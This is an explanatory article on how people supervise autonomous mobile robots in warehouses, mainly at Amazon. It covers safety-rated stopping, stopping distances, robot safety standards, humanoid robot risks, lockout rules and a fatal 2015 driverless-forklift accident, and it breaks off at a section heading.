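# Supervising autonomous mobile robots in warehouses, and what the practice shows for AI agents

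## The robots, the warehouse and the people who watch over them

In a robotic warehouse, driverless vehicles carry goods to and from people at fixed stations, who still do most of the handling. Other people supervise the vehicles, often hundreds at a time on a screen, and step in when one stops, makes a mistake or endangers someone. Offices that use AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions through software tools) are moving toward a similar arrangement, with which warehouses have more than a decade of experience.

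Amazon is the best-documented case. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million workers. Most of these machines only move things. Amazon has a few thousand robotic arms that can pick up an item or a parcel, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview that Amazon Robotics vice president Scott Dresser gave to *Ars Technica*.

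Much of the public detail about these warehouse floors comes from Amazon's job advertisements and promotional pages. The job advertisements are fair evidence that a duty exists, but weak evidence of how well anyone performs it.

### One order through the building

Amazon's center in Kent, Washington, has about 3,500 workers and can handle a million items a day. Staff unload goods from trucks onto a conveyor, and a worker at a station puts each item into a pod, a free-standing set of shelves. The pods fill four floors and stand in a fenced area reserved for robots, as Supply Chain Dive found on a tour of the site.

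When the order comes in, software picks out a pod that holds the item and sends a robot for it. The robots at Kent, called Hercules, are flat, wheeled and about 20 centimeters high, and Amazon says they can lift 1,250 pounds. A Hercules slides under the pod, raises it and carries it to a picking station at the edge of the fence. A projector lights up the right part of the pod, and a worker takes the item out and puts it in a tote, a reusable bin. The tote goes on to packing, where a machine may measure the item and apply just enough wrapping. People pack orders of several items by hand, and software proposes the box. At Kent, employees then take the finished parcels to the dock themselves.

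Other Amazon sites also use robots for that last stretch. Del Rey's *Inside Amazon's massive robot rollout* (2024) describes a site near Nashville where Robin arms lift envelopes one at a time onto small Pegasus vehicles, which carry them toward the dock. Amazon says that at its Nashville center, a Cardinal arm stacks packages on a wheeled cart, and a low robot called Proteus drives under the cart, lifts it and carries it toward the trucks.

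Software assigns all of these moves. A warehouse management system coordinates work across the whole building, including the work people do, and stores information such as when a truck is due. Below it, a fleet management system assigns tasks and routes to individual robots and receives their status reports. Traffic is the hard part, because the shortest route for one robot may block a dozen others on a floor as busy as Kent's. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon Robots Keep Getting Smarter* puts the fleet there at more than 3,000 mobile robots.

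Amazon now builds AI models to help coordinate its warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of the company's robots. One model uses data on a single robot and its neighbors, while another treats the whole warehouse floor as a kind of image. The paper tests the models on prediction. The well-known figure of a 10 percent improvement in travel times is Amazon's own forecast, reported in Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*.

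### Types of robot and types of floor

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows fixed or centrally assigned paths and stops at an obstacle instead of steering round it. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) senses its surroundings and plans its own route. Amazon calls its older drive units mobile robots, but they belong with the AGVs because they run along a grid of stickers on the floor and a central controller assigns each one a path. Proteus is Amazon's first AMR. It uses its sensors to find its position on a virtual map of the work area, receives a task from the warehouse system, and chooses its own path.

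For a supervisor, where a robot works matters at least as much as the robot itself. The drive units work behind fences, so preventing collisions with people is largely a matter of controlling who goes in. People who do go in wear a vest that makes nearby robots slow and stop. Proteus works without a fence, so it has to detect a cart, another robot or a person at any moment, and the people around it are busy with their own work. It chirps when something is in its way. After employees said they were not confident that an approaching robot had detected them, Del Rey writes, Amazon also gave it a pair of eyes that "look" up at workers.

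The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes a similar distinction. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of its manual for inspectors, defines a "collaborative" application as one designed for direct interaction between robots and workers. In a non-collaborative application, guards typically keep them apart. A mobile robot can be used in either kind of application, so the label depends on the use and the site as much as on the machine. The chapter also covers robot arms on mobile bases. These machines can hit people, as any vehicle can, and the arm can also trap a hand or drop a load.

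Amazon's robots still rarely share a floor with people. Proteus works at 25 US sites and only in their dock areas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In the building that Del Rey toured, dozens of the hundreds of robots could move about without a fence. Amazon is testing a new Proteus that can go anywhere in a center and takes instructions in plain language, and plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. A few trained people can redirect a robot today, but the new version might allow a much larger part of the shift to do so.

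### Stopping a robot and stepping in

An intervention is any human action that changes what a robot is doing, on the floor or from a distance. Many stops involve no human action. In a protective stop, a safety sensor halts the robot, which may then resume by itself. A person triggers an emergency stop, and the robot stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it. Under safety standards, stopping for a person is a safety-rated function, which means the maker builds and tests it to a stated reliability and keeps it separate from the navigation software.

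Remote staff can help in two ways. In remote guidance, a person answers a question or picks an option, and the robot then acts on it without being driven. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, the person controls the robot's motion directly over a network. On his tour, Del Rey watched a worker move a malfunctioning robot with a joystick. This is also direct control, but a worker standing near the robot can see what is behind it and doesn't depend on a camera or a connection.

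### Who supervises, and what each can see and do

Floor monitors work closest to the robots. At Kent they restart stalled machines and clear obstructions inside the fence. Their full title is Amnesty Floor Monitor. Amazon's job advertisement *Lead Fulfillment Associate* requires specific training to enter the robot floor. Around Proteus, floor monitors look for stray objects and spills. A monitor sees one robot and the few meters around it very well, but little of what is happening elsewhere.

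The person who dispatches the monitors, whom Amazon calls the quarterback, has the reverse problem. When Bloomberg Businessweek visited Kent in 2021, the quarterback's desk had nine screens that showed robots as blue dots, people as yellow figures and conveyors as green lines. The quarterback can follow the whole robot floor and send someone to a trouble spot, but the dots don't show what is lying in front of each robot.

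Flow controllers manage traffic and workload more than individual faults. At a sorting center near Denver, Amazon had five of them monitoring the traffic patterns of hundreds of drive units. Others work remotely. Staff in Tempe, Arizona, manage the flow settings of several centers at once. They advise managers on site and escalate problems, which means passing them to someone with more authority, more skill or physical access. Amazon expects them to know where their responsibilities end and those of the floor managers begin, and sets this out in written procedures. Operators now also have software advisers. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Eluna as an AI agent that helps them make decisions.

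Maintenance technicians are allowed to open the robots up. In Nashville, they take each Proteus apart every 13 weeks to clean its cameras, sensors and wheels and run diagnostic tests. This also helps protect people who share the floor with the robots, since a robot with a dirty lens may fail to detect someone. More automation has meant more of these jobs, at least at Amazon's newest kind of center. Amazon says the advanced robotics at its Shreveport, Louisiana, site require 30 percent more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff, Automated Warehouse reported.

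Amazon's technical support engineers work remotely around the clock, using tickets, logs and dashboards. They guide on-site technicians, who handle the robot, through a fault and escalate when necessary. A separate team, GO-AI, takes the tasks that automated vision systems cannot settle with high confidence, according to Amazon's *Program Manger I ACES, GO-AI*. That comes close to remote guidance in the strict sense. The same team also recruits people for "tele-operation", but Amazon links that work to developing and testing robots, which is different from driving them through a normal shift.

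Amazon makes and operates its robots, so its remote staff and the people on the floor work for the same company. Elsewhere, the remote staff may work for the vendor. Symbotic, which sells warehouse automation, has a team that remotely recovers customers' robots from errors. According to Symbotic's *Teleoperations*, this work also helps train the AI models behind the system. A third company, the integrator, may have adapted the robots to the site and connected them to the warehouse's systems, so a stalled robot can involve the warehouse operator, the vendor and the integrator.

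Safety managers have the broadest responsibilities but are the least involved in individual stoppages. Amazon counted more than 8,000 safety and health professionals in about 2023. Its robotics safety engineers test hardware and software updates before wide release, and others examine new equipment early in its design for risks to operators, maintainers and bystanders. Safety staff therefore have most of their influence before a robot reaches the warehouse floor.

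### Three meanings of supervision

People in the trade use "supervision" for three jobs that have little in common. The first is preventing contact injuries by keeping moving machines away from people. The second is keeping goods moving by finding stopped robots, jams and failed tasks and restarting the work. The third is managing workers' pace by setting how many items a person should pick or stow in an hour and acting when someone falls short. This third job is supervision of people, and software does much of it.

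Much of the day goes to keeping goods moving, and a good part of that is handing work back to people. Vulcan, an Amazon robotic arm that reaches into the high and low compartments of a pod, got the item out in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9 percent) in the first three months of 2025. Huxiu reports that planning failed for about 19.4 percent of requests and that those jobs went to people. Nobody gets hurt when this happens, but the pod has to make an extra trip, which adds traffic.

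Robots also changed the pace of work. Del Rey writes that pickers walked 10 to 20 miles a day among the shelves before the Kiva robots arrived. Afterwards the robots brought the shelves to the pickers, and Amazon expected more picks per hour. Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University whom Wilkins quotes, sees two differences from older automation: the robot is physically close to the worker, and it "has the ability to dictate the pace of work." At Kent, a fence keeps the Hercules robots away from the picker, but the arriving pods still set the picker's pace.

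The three jobs can conflict, sometimes within a single post. In its advertisement, Amazon asks the quarterback to lead "safe and effective" dispatch of floor monitors while ensuring "minimum impact on downstream operations." But each time a monitor enters the fenced area, nearby robots have to slow or stop, and pods reach the pickers late. The quarterback can wait for a quiet moment, which keeps goods moving but leaves the obstruction in place, or send a monitor at once and hope for a quick job, which puts the monitor under time pressure.

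Pressure to work fast can undo safety training in much the same way. Beth Gutelius, a researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago who had interviewed warehouse operators around the country, told Fortune (2019) that workers did learn how to work safely with robots, but that high productivity standards made it very difficult to do so. One Nevada warehouse worker told Bloomberg Businessweek that colleagues piled so many items on shelves that the shelves were in danger of collapsing. If an overfilled pod drops something on the robot floor, a monitor has to go in and fetch it, so a stowing target can end up both blocking robot traffic and putting a person among moving machines.

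The three jobs also call for different rules about when to overrule the software. In 2019 Amazon told managers at Kent to rely on AutoFlow, a program that recommends staffing levels for each station every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but were encouraged to hold back. Evan Shobe, then head of the shipping department, recalled the message as "let the train run into the wall and let them learn from it." At first the program sent workers to new stations and ordered them back a couple of hours later, but it improved over time. Letting the software make mistakes was defensible for a staffing plan, where an error meant a wasted walk, but would be unacceptable for a robot that is learning to stop for people.

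## Limiting harm before any supervisor acts

A mobile robot moving at a brisk walking pace covers 1.5 meters in the second after someone steps in front of it, which is too little time for a remote supervisor to do anything useful. The quarterback at Kent sees the robots only as dots, and even someone watching the right camera at the right moment would have to recognize the danger, press a button and wait for the command to cross a network. The first safeguard therefore has to be a safety-rated function that works without anyone's attention and can override the navigation software.

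OSHA's manual for inspectors puts protective measures in a similar order. In its three-step method, the maker designs hazards out of the machine, the integrator adds guards and other protective devices, and the employer deals with the remaining risk through procedures, training and protective equipment. Supervision belongs to the employer's step, among the measures the manual ranks as generally the least effective.

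### A safety system separate from navigation

The navigation software on an AMR is complicated, changes with updates, and makes mistakes. The safety system is much simpler. A dedicated controller reads a few inputs, such as laser scanners, bumpers, stop buttons and measured wheel speed. If any input crosses a set limit, the controller stops the drive, whatever the navigation software has commanded. It usually doesn't need to intervene, because the navigation software has already slowed the robot or steered it away.

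Engineers grade such a function by how often it is likely to fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, explains that the main safety functions of industrial robots typically have to reach "performance level d". That level corresponds to between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. This rate is per robot, so a fleet of a thousand robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have between one such failure every two years and five a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, since a person would also have to be in the way before anyone found the fault, but the number of failures across a fleet is a good reason to have more than one layer of protection.

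Failure rates per hour are a better measure for scanners and relays, which break down at fairly predictable rates, than for AI models, whose errors depend on what is in front of the camera. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that the safety system must behave predictably even when AI perception fails, and EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) also favors keeping the safety system separate from AI perception. But a simple safety system also stops the robot for harmless objects. A laser scanner cannot distinguish an ankle from a strip of loose plastic wrap, so it halts the robot for both, and someone may have to remove the wrap.

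### From fences to stop buttons

Site layout comes first because it can keep people and robots from meeting. A fixed fence blocks access, while an interlocked gate also signals the machines to stop when someone opens it. Layout can also create hazards. OSHA's manual describes a worker who entered a running robot arm's working area and was pinned between the arm and a post. It lists two possible causes: the worker could get in without triggering a protective stop, and the post, which the accident report called a "safety pole," had created a place to be crushed. A rack or column beside a mobile robot's route can likewise turn a bump into a crushing injury.

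Where people and robots share a floor, speed limits apply by zone. A site might allow full speed in a long empty aisle and half speed near packing stations. If the limit exists only in the fleet management system, a software error can remove it. A safety-rated limit is more dependable, because the safety controller measures the robot's speed and stops the robot when it goes too fast.

Warehouse robots detect people mainly with laser scanners. A typical scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane close to the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The integrator or maker sets two fields in that plane. An object in the outer, warning field makes the robot slow down, and an object in the inner, stop field triggers a protective stop. Both fields usually grow longer as the robot speeds up. Letting the robot resume once the field is clear saves a trip by a floor monitor,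 but it relies on the assumption that nobody is there if the sensor detects nothing. In another accident in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the system was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

Lights and horns, including Proteus's chirp, are awareness devices in OSHA's terms, and employers should use them only alongside other safeguards.

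A contact bumper is a switch along the robot's edge that triggers a stop when something presses it. The robot has already touched the person by then, so the bumper protects them only if the robot can stop within the few centimeters the bumper compresses. In practice, the robot must be barely moving or have already slowed down because of its scanner. The last layer is the emergency stop, a button on the robot, on a nearby post or on a handheld control. It is useful when the automatic layers have missed something or a person is already trapped, but someone has to be close enough to see the trouble and reach the button.

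### How far a robot travels before it stops

The stop field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop. A simple version of the calculation is:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

The first term is the distance the robot covers before its brakes begin to act, while the scanner detects the object and the controller responds. The second is the distance it covers while braking. The margin allows for measurement errors and leaves a gap between the stopped robot and the object. The figures below are illustrative and assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a deceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared and a margin of 0.2 meters.

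| Speed (m/s) | Before braking (m) | While braking (m) | Margin (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2.0 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.20 | 2.13 |

Increasing a robot's speed by a third, from 1.5 to 2 meters per second, increases its stopping distance by about half, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. This is why slowing a robot down near people helps so much. A bumper cannot replace a scanner, because at 1.5 meters per second the robot needs 1.2 meters to stop even without the margin, and no practical bumper is that deep.

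By the same formula, relying on a remote person to stop the robot would lengthen the stopping distance. Suppose noticing the danger, pressing a button and sending the command add one second in all, which is optimistic. The total distance then rises from 1.4 to 2.9 meters at 1.5 meters per second, and from about 2.1 to 4.1 meters at 2 meters per second.

On a real site, a robot may need more distance than the original example suggests. If a heavy load or a slippery floor cuts braking to 1 meter per second squared, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second needs almost 1.8 meters to stop instead of 1.4. The formula assumes that the person stands still. The robot in the original example takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking toward it at 1.2 meters per second would cover nearly 1.6 meters in that time. Its scanner would have to detect the person from about 3 meters away for the robot to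 stop before they meet.

According to Prather and Keller, standards for mobile robots require enough separation for a safe stop, a distance that varies with the robot and the site. ISO 4448-1, a technical report on robots in public places, instead introduces a "shy distance," a minimum gap that a robot should try to keep from untrained bystanders. A fixed gap is easier for bystanders to understand, but it could stop traffic in a narrow warehouse aisle.

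### What each standard covers

Several standards apply to these machines, divided by type of machine and by who has to do the work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the international ones. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves standards written by industry bodies, such as the R15 series from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. OSHA's manual advises employers to write the robot standards into their contracts with integrators and to check compliance when they accept the finished installation.

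| Standard | What it covers | Mainly addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and their systems | Makers and integrators |
| ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 | Driverless industrial trucks, including AGVs, in the US | Makers and users |
| R15.08 Part 1 (2020, reaffirmed 2026) | The industrial mobile robot itself | Makers |
| R15.08 Part 2 (2023) | Mobile robots and fleets adapted to a particular site | Integrators |
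| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | Industrial robots, chiefly arms, and their applications and work cells | Makers and integrators |
| R15.06-2025 | US adoption of ISO 10218, with an added part on use | Makers, integrators and users |

R15.08 Part 1 requires the maker to produce a robot whose risk is acceptable in a "specified operating environment" that the maker documents, as ANSI explains. The standard is intended mainly for structured or semi-structured workplaces where the people dealing with the robots have been trained. That assumption doesn't cover a truck driver who walks onto a loading dock to ask about a delivery, or a temporary worker who missed the briefing. ANSI reaffirmed the 2020 text in 2026 without technical changes.

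Part 2 of R15.08, published in October 2023, addresses the site rather than the robot itself. Before then, integrators of mobile robots had only general machinery safety requirements to follow, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications*. Part 2 covers how robots interact with workstations, charging stations and other equipment, and the changes that a particular building requires. It also treats a fleet as a system in its own right, which matters because a robot that is safe alone may still block an exit when forty others are queuing behind it. Part 3, from 2026, covers users' responsibilities.

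The line between a truck and a mobile robot is not always obvious, and ANSI sells R15.08 Part 1 in packages with B56.5 and ISO 3691-4. Mobile robots that are not trucks still have no dedicated ISO safety standard. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* describes a working draft, ISO 26058-1, that would fill this gap and leave trucks to ISO 3691-4.

An arm on a mobile base requires another standard, because ISO 10218 covers the arm but not the risks of moving it around the building. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) reported that A3 published the complete revised arm standard, R15.06-2025, on October 29, 2025. The parts that adopt ISO 10218 are 374 pages long, up from 162 in the 2012 edition. They spell out safety functions that the older text only implied, and ANSI notes that they make cyberattacks part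 of safety planning. They also replace the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application," which OSHA's manual already uses, although the manual still refers to the 2012 edition.

### Contact-force limits and heavy vehicles

The standards for robot arms allow two main ways of working close to people. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors make the robot slow down or keep its distance as someone approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set these limits for different parts of the body. ISO has since incorporated the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, as Humanoid Liability, a website on humanoid robot law and insurance, also notes.

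These limits are a few hundred newtons at most, which a light, slow arm can meet but a loaded vehicle at normal speed cannot. A robot that weighs 500 kilograms with its load, which is less than a Hercules can lift, carries about 560 joules of energy at 1.5 meters per second. If it hit a person standing against a rack, stopping it over 5 centimeters of padding and body would take an average force of about 11,000 newtons. To keep the force down to 300 newtons, the padding would have to be almost 2 meters deep. A person with room to move back would absorb less of the energy but could be knocked down or run over.

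So for a heavy vehicle, nearly all the protection has to come from stopping before contact. The force limits become useful again once a robot parks and its arm starts working next to someone.

### What the safety layer misses

A scanner near the floor detects feet and ankles, pallets and the legs of racks, but not a tabletop, a person leaning over from a platform, or the robot's own load sticking out above it. Suppose a load extends half a meter beyond the front of the robot in the earlier example. The scanner detects a person at 1.4 meters and the robot stops after 1.2, leaving a gap of 20 centimeters in front of its body. But the load hits the person at about 0.95 meters per second while the robot is still braking, even though every safety device has worked as intended. The integrator can prevent this with a longer stop field, a lower speed or a limit on load size, but can choose among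 them only if told what the robot will carry.

Raised forks cause a similar problem on driverless forklifts. Forks at chest height pass above the plane of a scanner at ankle height. A high load also makes the truck less stable and is more likely to fall when the truck brakes hard. Makers can add sensors higher up, but Prather and Keller report that B56.5 makes the user, in this case the warehouse, responsible for keeping a load stable and in place. The user also decides whether anyone needs to verify this. B56.5 gives no test methods for controlled stability.

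The scanner also cannot detect a person behind a rack at a blind corner. If someone can first come into view only 1 meter ahead, the robot in the example has to approach the corner at about 1.1 meters per second or less, and slower still if people tend to walk out quickly. A speed zone can enforce this limit. A warehouse can also mount sensors on the building. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* describes a design from the chipmaker Nvidia in which external cameras and AI agents help robots adjust their behavior. Such a camera can cover both sides of a corner, but the warning has to reach the robot, so the robot must also slow down when the connection fails.

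The hardest gap to notice is a change made after a site's risk assessment, such as a new rack, larger boxes for the holiday season or a more slippery floor coating. OSHA expects employers to keep checking that conditions still match the original installation, including how well the robot stops and whether the safety distances are still right. Its manual recommends comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the safety settings, as a quick way to find out whether anyone has altered them. This will show if a technician has shortened a stop field to get rid of nuisance stops, but someone still has to walk the route to find a moved rack, because moving it doesn't change the settings.

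### Humanoid robots, which can fall when they stop

All of this depends on a robot being safe once it stops. A wheeled robot that loses power stays in place once its brakes engage, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance and can fall if its power is cut. In data on more than 160 humanoid models, Prather and Keller found an average height of 163 centimeters and an average weight of 66 kilograms. Such a robot can stop a short distance from a person and still fall on them. To cover a full-length fall, the 20-centimeter margin in the stopping calculation would have to grow to more than 1.6 meters.

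Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system on Digit, its humanoid robot that carries totes in warehouses and factories. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that this created a new hazard, because Digit fell if communication with the controller failed. The next version put the safety controller inside the robot, where it can override the main control system, and added a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt under power before the power is cut. Agility still kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

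A controlled halt solves only part of the problem. Safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to take a step or swing an arm to stay upright, and the arm could hit someone. Performance levels are also hard to apply to balance. Prather and Keller point out that a robot's chance of recovering its balance depends on its task and surroundings, and that risks can arise without any part failing. For example, a robot with no faults can still slip on a wet floor. They suggest borrowing from self-driving cars, where engineers also analyze situations in which a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

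At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then at Agility, said that there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids, Tech Briefs reported. She meant robots that can share a space with people without handling the same object at the same time. Agility now says it has built one, a humanoid for work close to people that it unveiled in September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes mechanical sense because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. A launch can show that the robot is able to do this, but not how often it fails to. A robot that kneels for every passer-by would also get little work done in a busy aisle.

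The new Digit also departs from the rule against using AI in the safety layer. Before the launch, Agility said it was using an Nvidia computing platform to run human detection on board as a safety function. It argues that developers can justify this by measuring how well the models perform, detecting their failures and monitoring them after deployment. This approach is reasonable, and cameras could detect the overhanging loads and leaning people that a flat scanner misses. But AI detection requires much more evidence than a scanner does, and that evidence has to be renewed when the model or the site changes.

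Standards for these robots are still in preparation. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes a draft, ISO 25785-1, for machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power." The draft covers such robots however they move, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover integration. By June 2026 the draft had reached consultation within the responsible committee and still faced a wider round of comments and voting. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), written by a participant in the working group, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028.

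China's industry ministry has proposed its own set of at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On December 2, 2026, Xinhua reported that the ministry was also seeking comments on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on mechanical safety. These are plans to write standards, so they do not yet specify how a humanoid should stop.

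In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research and makes recommendations but does not regulate, is still gathering views. On November 23, 2026, it published eight questions about humanoid robots at work, and it will take comments until February 22, 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) summarizes the main ones:

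- Which tasks could humanoids handle, and how might their safety benefits and risks compare with those of other robots?
- How might they affect workers, for example in trust and workload?
- Which hazards deserve the most attention?
- What tests or measures would show how safe they are under realistic working conditions?
- Which safety controls and design features should have priority?

The notice proposes no new rules. The question about tests may be the most urgent for anyone buying a humanoid now. In September 2025, Prather and Keller reported finding no published standard test method specifically for humanoids, and no standard procedure for checking that a balance safety function works. Without these, a warehouse has to rely on the maker's own tests or keep the robot behind a fence.

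## Clearing a stopped robot on the warehouse floor

When a safety system works well, it stops the robot, and someone then has to walk up to it. That person may reach into spaces that no sensor covers, remove the object that is keeping the robot still, and stand on a route that other robots use. OSHA's manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during jobs such as installation, testing and maintenance.

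An older OSHA instruction described a new kind of employee, the "corrective maintenance worker," who was normally present whenever the robots ran and freed them when they jammed. Someone who stands beside one robot arm all day has usually seen why it stopped, but a warehouse floor monitor who comes from elsewhere to one robot among hundreds has to find out the cause.

### The procedure

OSHA's manual recommends a written procedure for any activity whose steps have to happen in a set order. For a stopped mobile robot, a sound order is:

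1. Find out why the robot stopped before going near it. The fleet management system may report an obstacle, a flat battery, a lost position or an emergency stop. If a colleague pressed the emergency stop, find that colleague first. If remote staff can free the robot, nobody has to go in.
2. Close the area to other robots. The dispatcher blocks the surrounding cells or the aisle in the fleet management system, and the monitor checks that traffic has really stopped coming.
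3. Put the robot in a state it cannot leave by itself. At a minimum, press its emergency stop. Support any raised forks or load, which can fall even without power, and lock out the power if the job requires it.
4. Clear the fault, and take away loose plastic, dropped goods and tools.
5. Withdraw from the robot's path and check that nobody else is still near it.
6. Reset the robot from a place with a clear view of it.
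7. Watch it restart and drive off, then reopen the area.

Finding out why a robot stopped includes identifying anything that has fallen, since it may be dangerous. According to Engadget's *Amazon made a vest to keep robots from pummeling humans*, a robot in an Amazon warehouse reportedly punctured a can of bear repellent in late 2018, and 24 workers went to the hospital.

Closing the area is a bigger job with mobile robots than with fixed ones. A robot arm stays in its cell, so a gate can protect whoever is working there. In a talk on mobile robots, A3 (2022) described the entire facility as the "cell," because the hazard zone moves with each robot.

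The emergency stop matters even when a machine seems idle. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a man operating a demolition robot with a control worn at his waist. He tried to move the robot's power cable without first putting the robot in emergency stop, and bumped the control against it. The robot moved and pinned him against a wall.

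Omron's *Let's Get Practical* quotes a safety standard under which the person restarting a machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in the protected space. There should also be an unobstructed view of that space from the controls. Because the quarterback works at a desk, someone on the floor needs to confirm that everyone is out before the reset.

### Lockout and when the law requires it

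Lockout means isolating a machine's power with a physical lock, so that nobody can turn it back on by accident. On a battery-powered robot, the worker opens the main disconnect or unplugs the battery, fixes a personal lock over it and keeps the key. The worker also releases or blocks stored energy, such as a raised load, a compressed spring or a charged capacitor, and then tries the controls to confirm that the machine does not respond. An emergency stop protects the worker less, because it interrupts only the control circuit and a passer-by may be able to reset it. OSHA's manual describes a worker who accidentally tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot. The robot's arm struck the colleague's hand, an accident that a lock on the power would have prevented.

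US law requires lockout when someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly and hurt them. Servicing includes cleaning and unjamming under the rule, as a reader's letter in Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout exception ‘not as simple as it appears’* notes. OSHA's *Relationship of 1910.147, The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* lists the conditions for exempting minor servicing. The task must take place during production and be routine, repetitive and integral to that production. The employer must also protect the worker effectively by other means, such as a local disconnect or a switch under that worker's exclusive control.

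It is debatable whether pulling plastic wrap off a stalled forklift qualifies for the exemption from lockout/tagout. OSHA (2003) wrote in a letter that the exemption may cover tasks such as clearing paper jams and cleaning lenses. But in OSHA's training case *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, unjamming a robot arm does not qualify, because it happens outside normal production and without effective alternative protection. The employer has to prove that the exemption applies, according to an OSHA letter reproduced in J. J. Keller's *lockout tagout and the provisions for testing or positioning of machines*.

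In practice, the two readings lead to similar precautions. Even under the exemption, the worker needs to hold the robot still in a way that nobody else can undo. An emergency stop might be enough for removing a loose strip within easy reach, if the worker stays beside the button and nobody can reset the robot remotely. It would not be enough for work inside the drive mechanism.

Some tasks need power, such as watching a wheel turn. OSHA (2024) said in a letter that an employer may restore power for these tasks, but only for as long as the test takes and in a fixed order. Workers first clear away tools and materials, then everyone leaves the danger area, and then the locks come off. The technician can then switch on the machine, with effective protection in place, and must isolate and lock it again before any further servicing. OSHA did not accept the "alternative methods" in two ANSI standards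 as a general substitute for lockout.

### The death at a water-bottling warehouse

On December 9, 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water-bottling company in Washington State, where he had worked for about a year. The main account is *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), by the state's Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) program and workplace safety division.

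The company moved pallets of bottled water with driverless forklifts that navigated by lasers and reflectors. When a sensor detected an obstacle, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, then immediately started moving again. The maker's manual told workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing anything, which would have kept the forklift still until someone reset it by hand.

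That day, one of the alarms went off. Soon after, a colleague heard noises over the radio, looked into the warehouse and saw the man slumped over one of the vehicles. The vehicle started moving again. The colleague hurried over, triggered the emergency stop, saw severe injuries to the man's chest and jaw, and called 911. Emergency responders arrived within minutes and took him to a hospital, where he died.

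Investigators believe he was trying to remove a strip of plastic wrap from under the raised forks and had not triggered the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath the forks, outside the sensor's field. Once the strip was out of the way, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered its forks, crushing him against its wheel cover.

The investigators recommended that employers write the maker's safety requirements into their own procedures and train workers in the specific hazards of these vehicles. They also recommended that employers stress that workers must follow the procedure every time, and use refresher training and spot checks to make sure they do. The account cites a state rule, the Washington State Legislature's *Protect employees around PITs*, that forbids employers from letting anyone under the raised part of a powered truck, loaded or not.

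The account appeared more than two years after the death, but it carries a note that it rests on "preliminary data ONLY" and makes no final determination of the cause. Schoonover and colleagues give the same explanation, but several of them work for the FACE program, so this is not independent confirmation.

### How a nuisance stop became fatal

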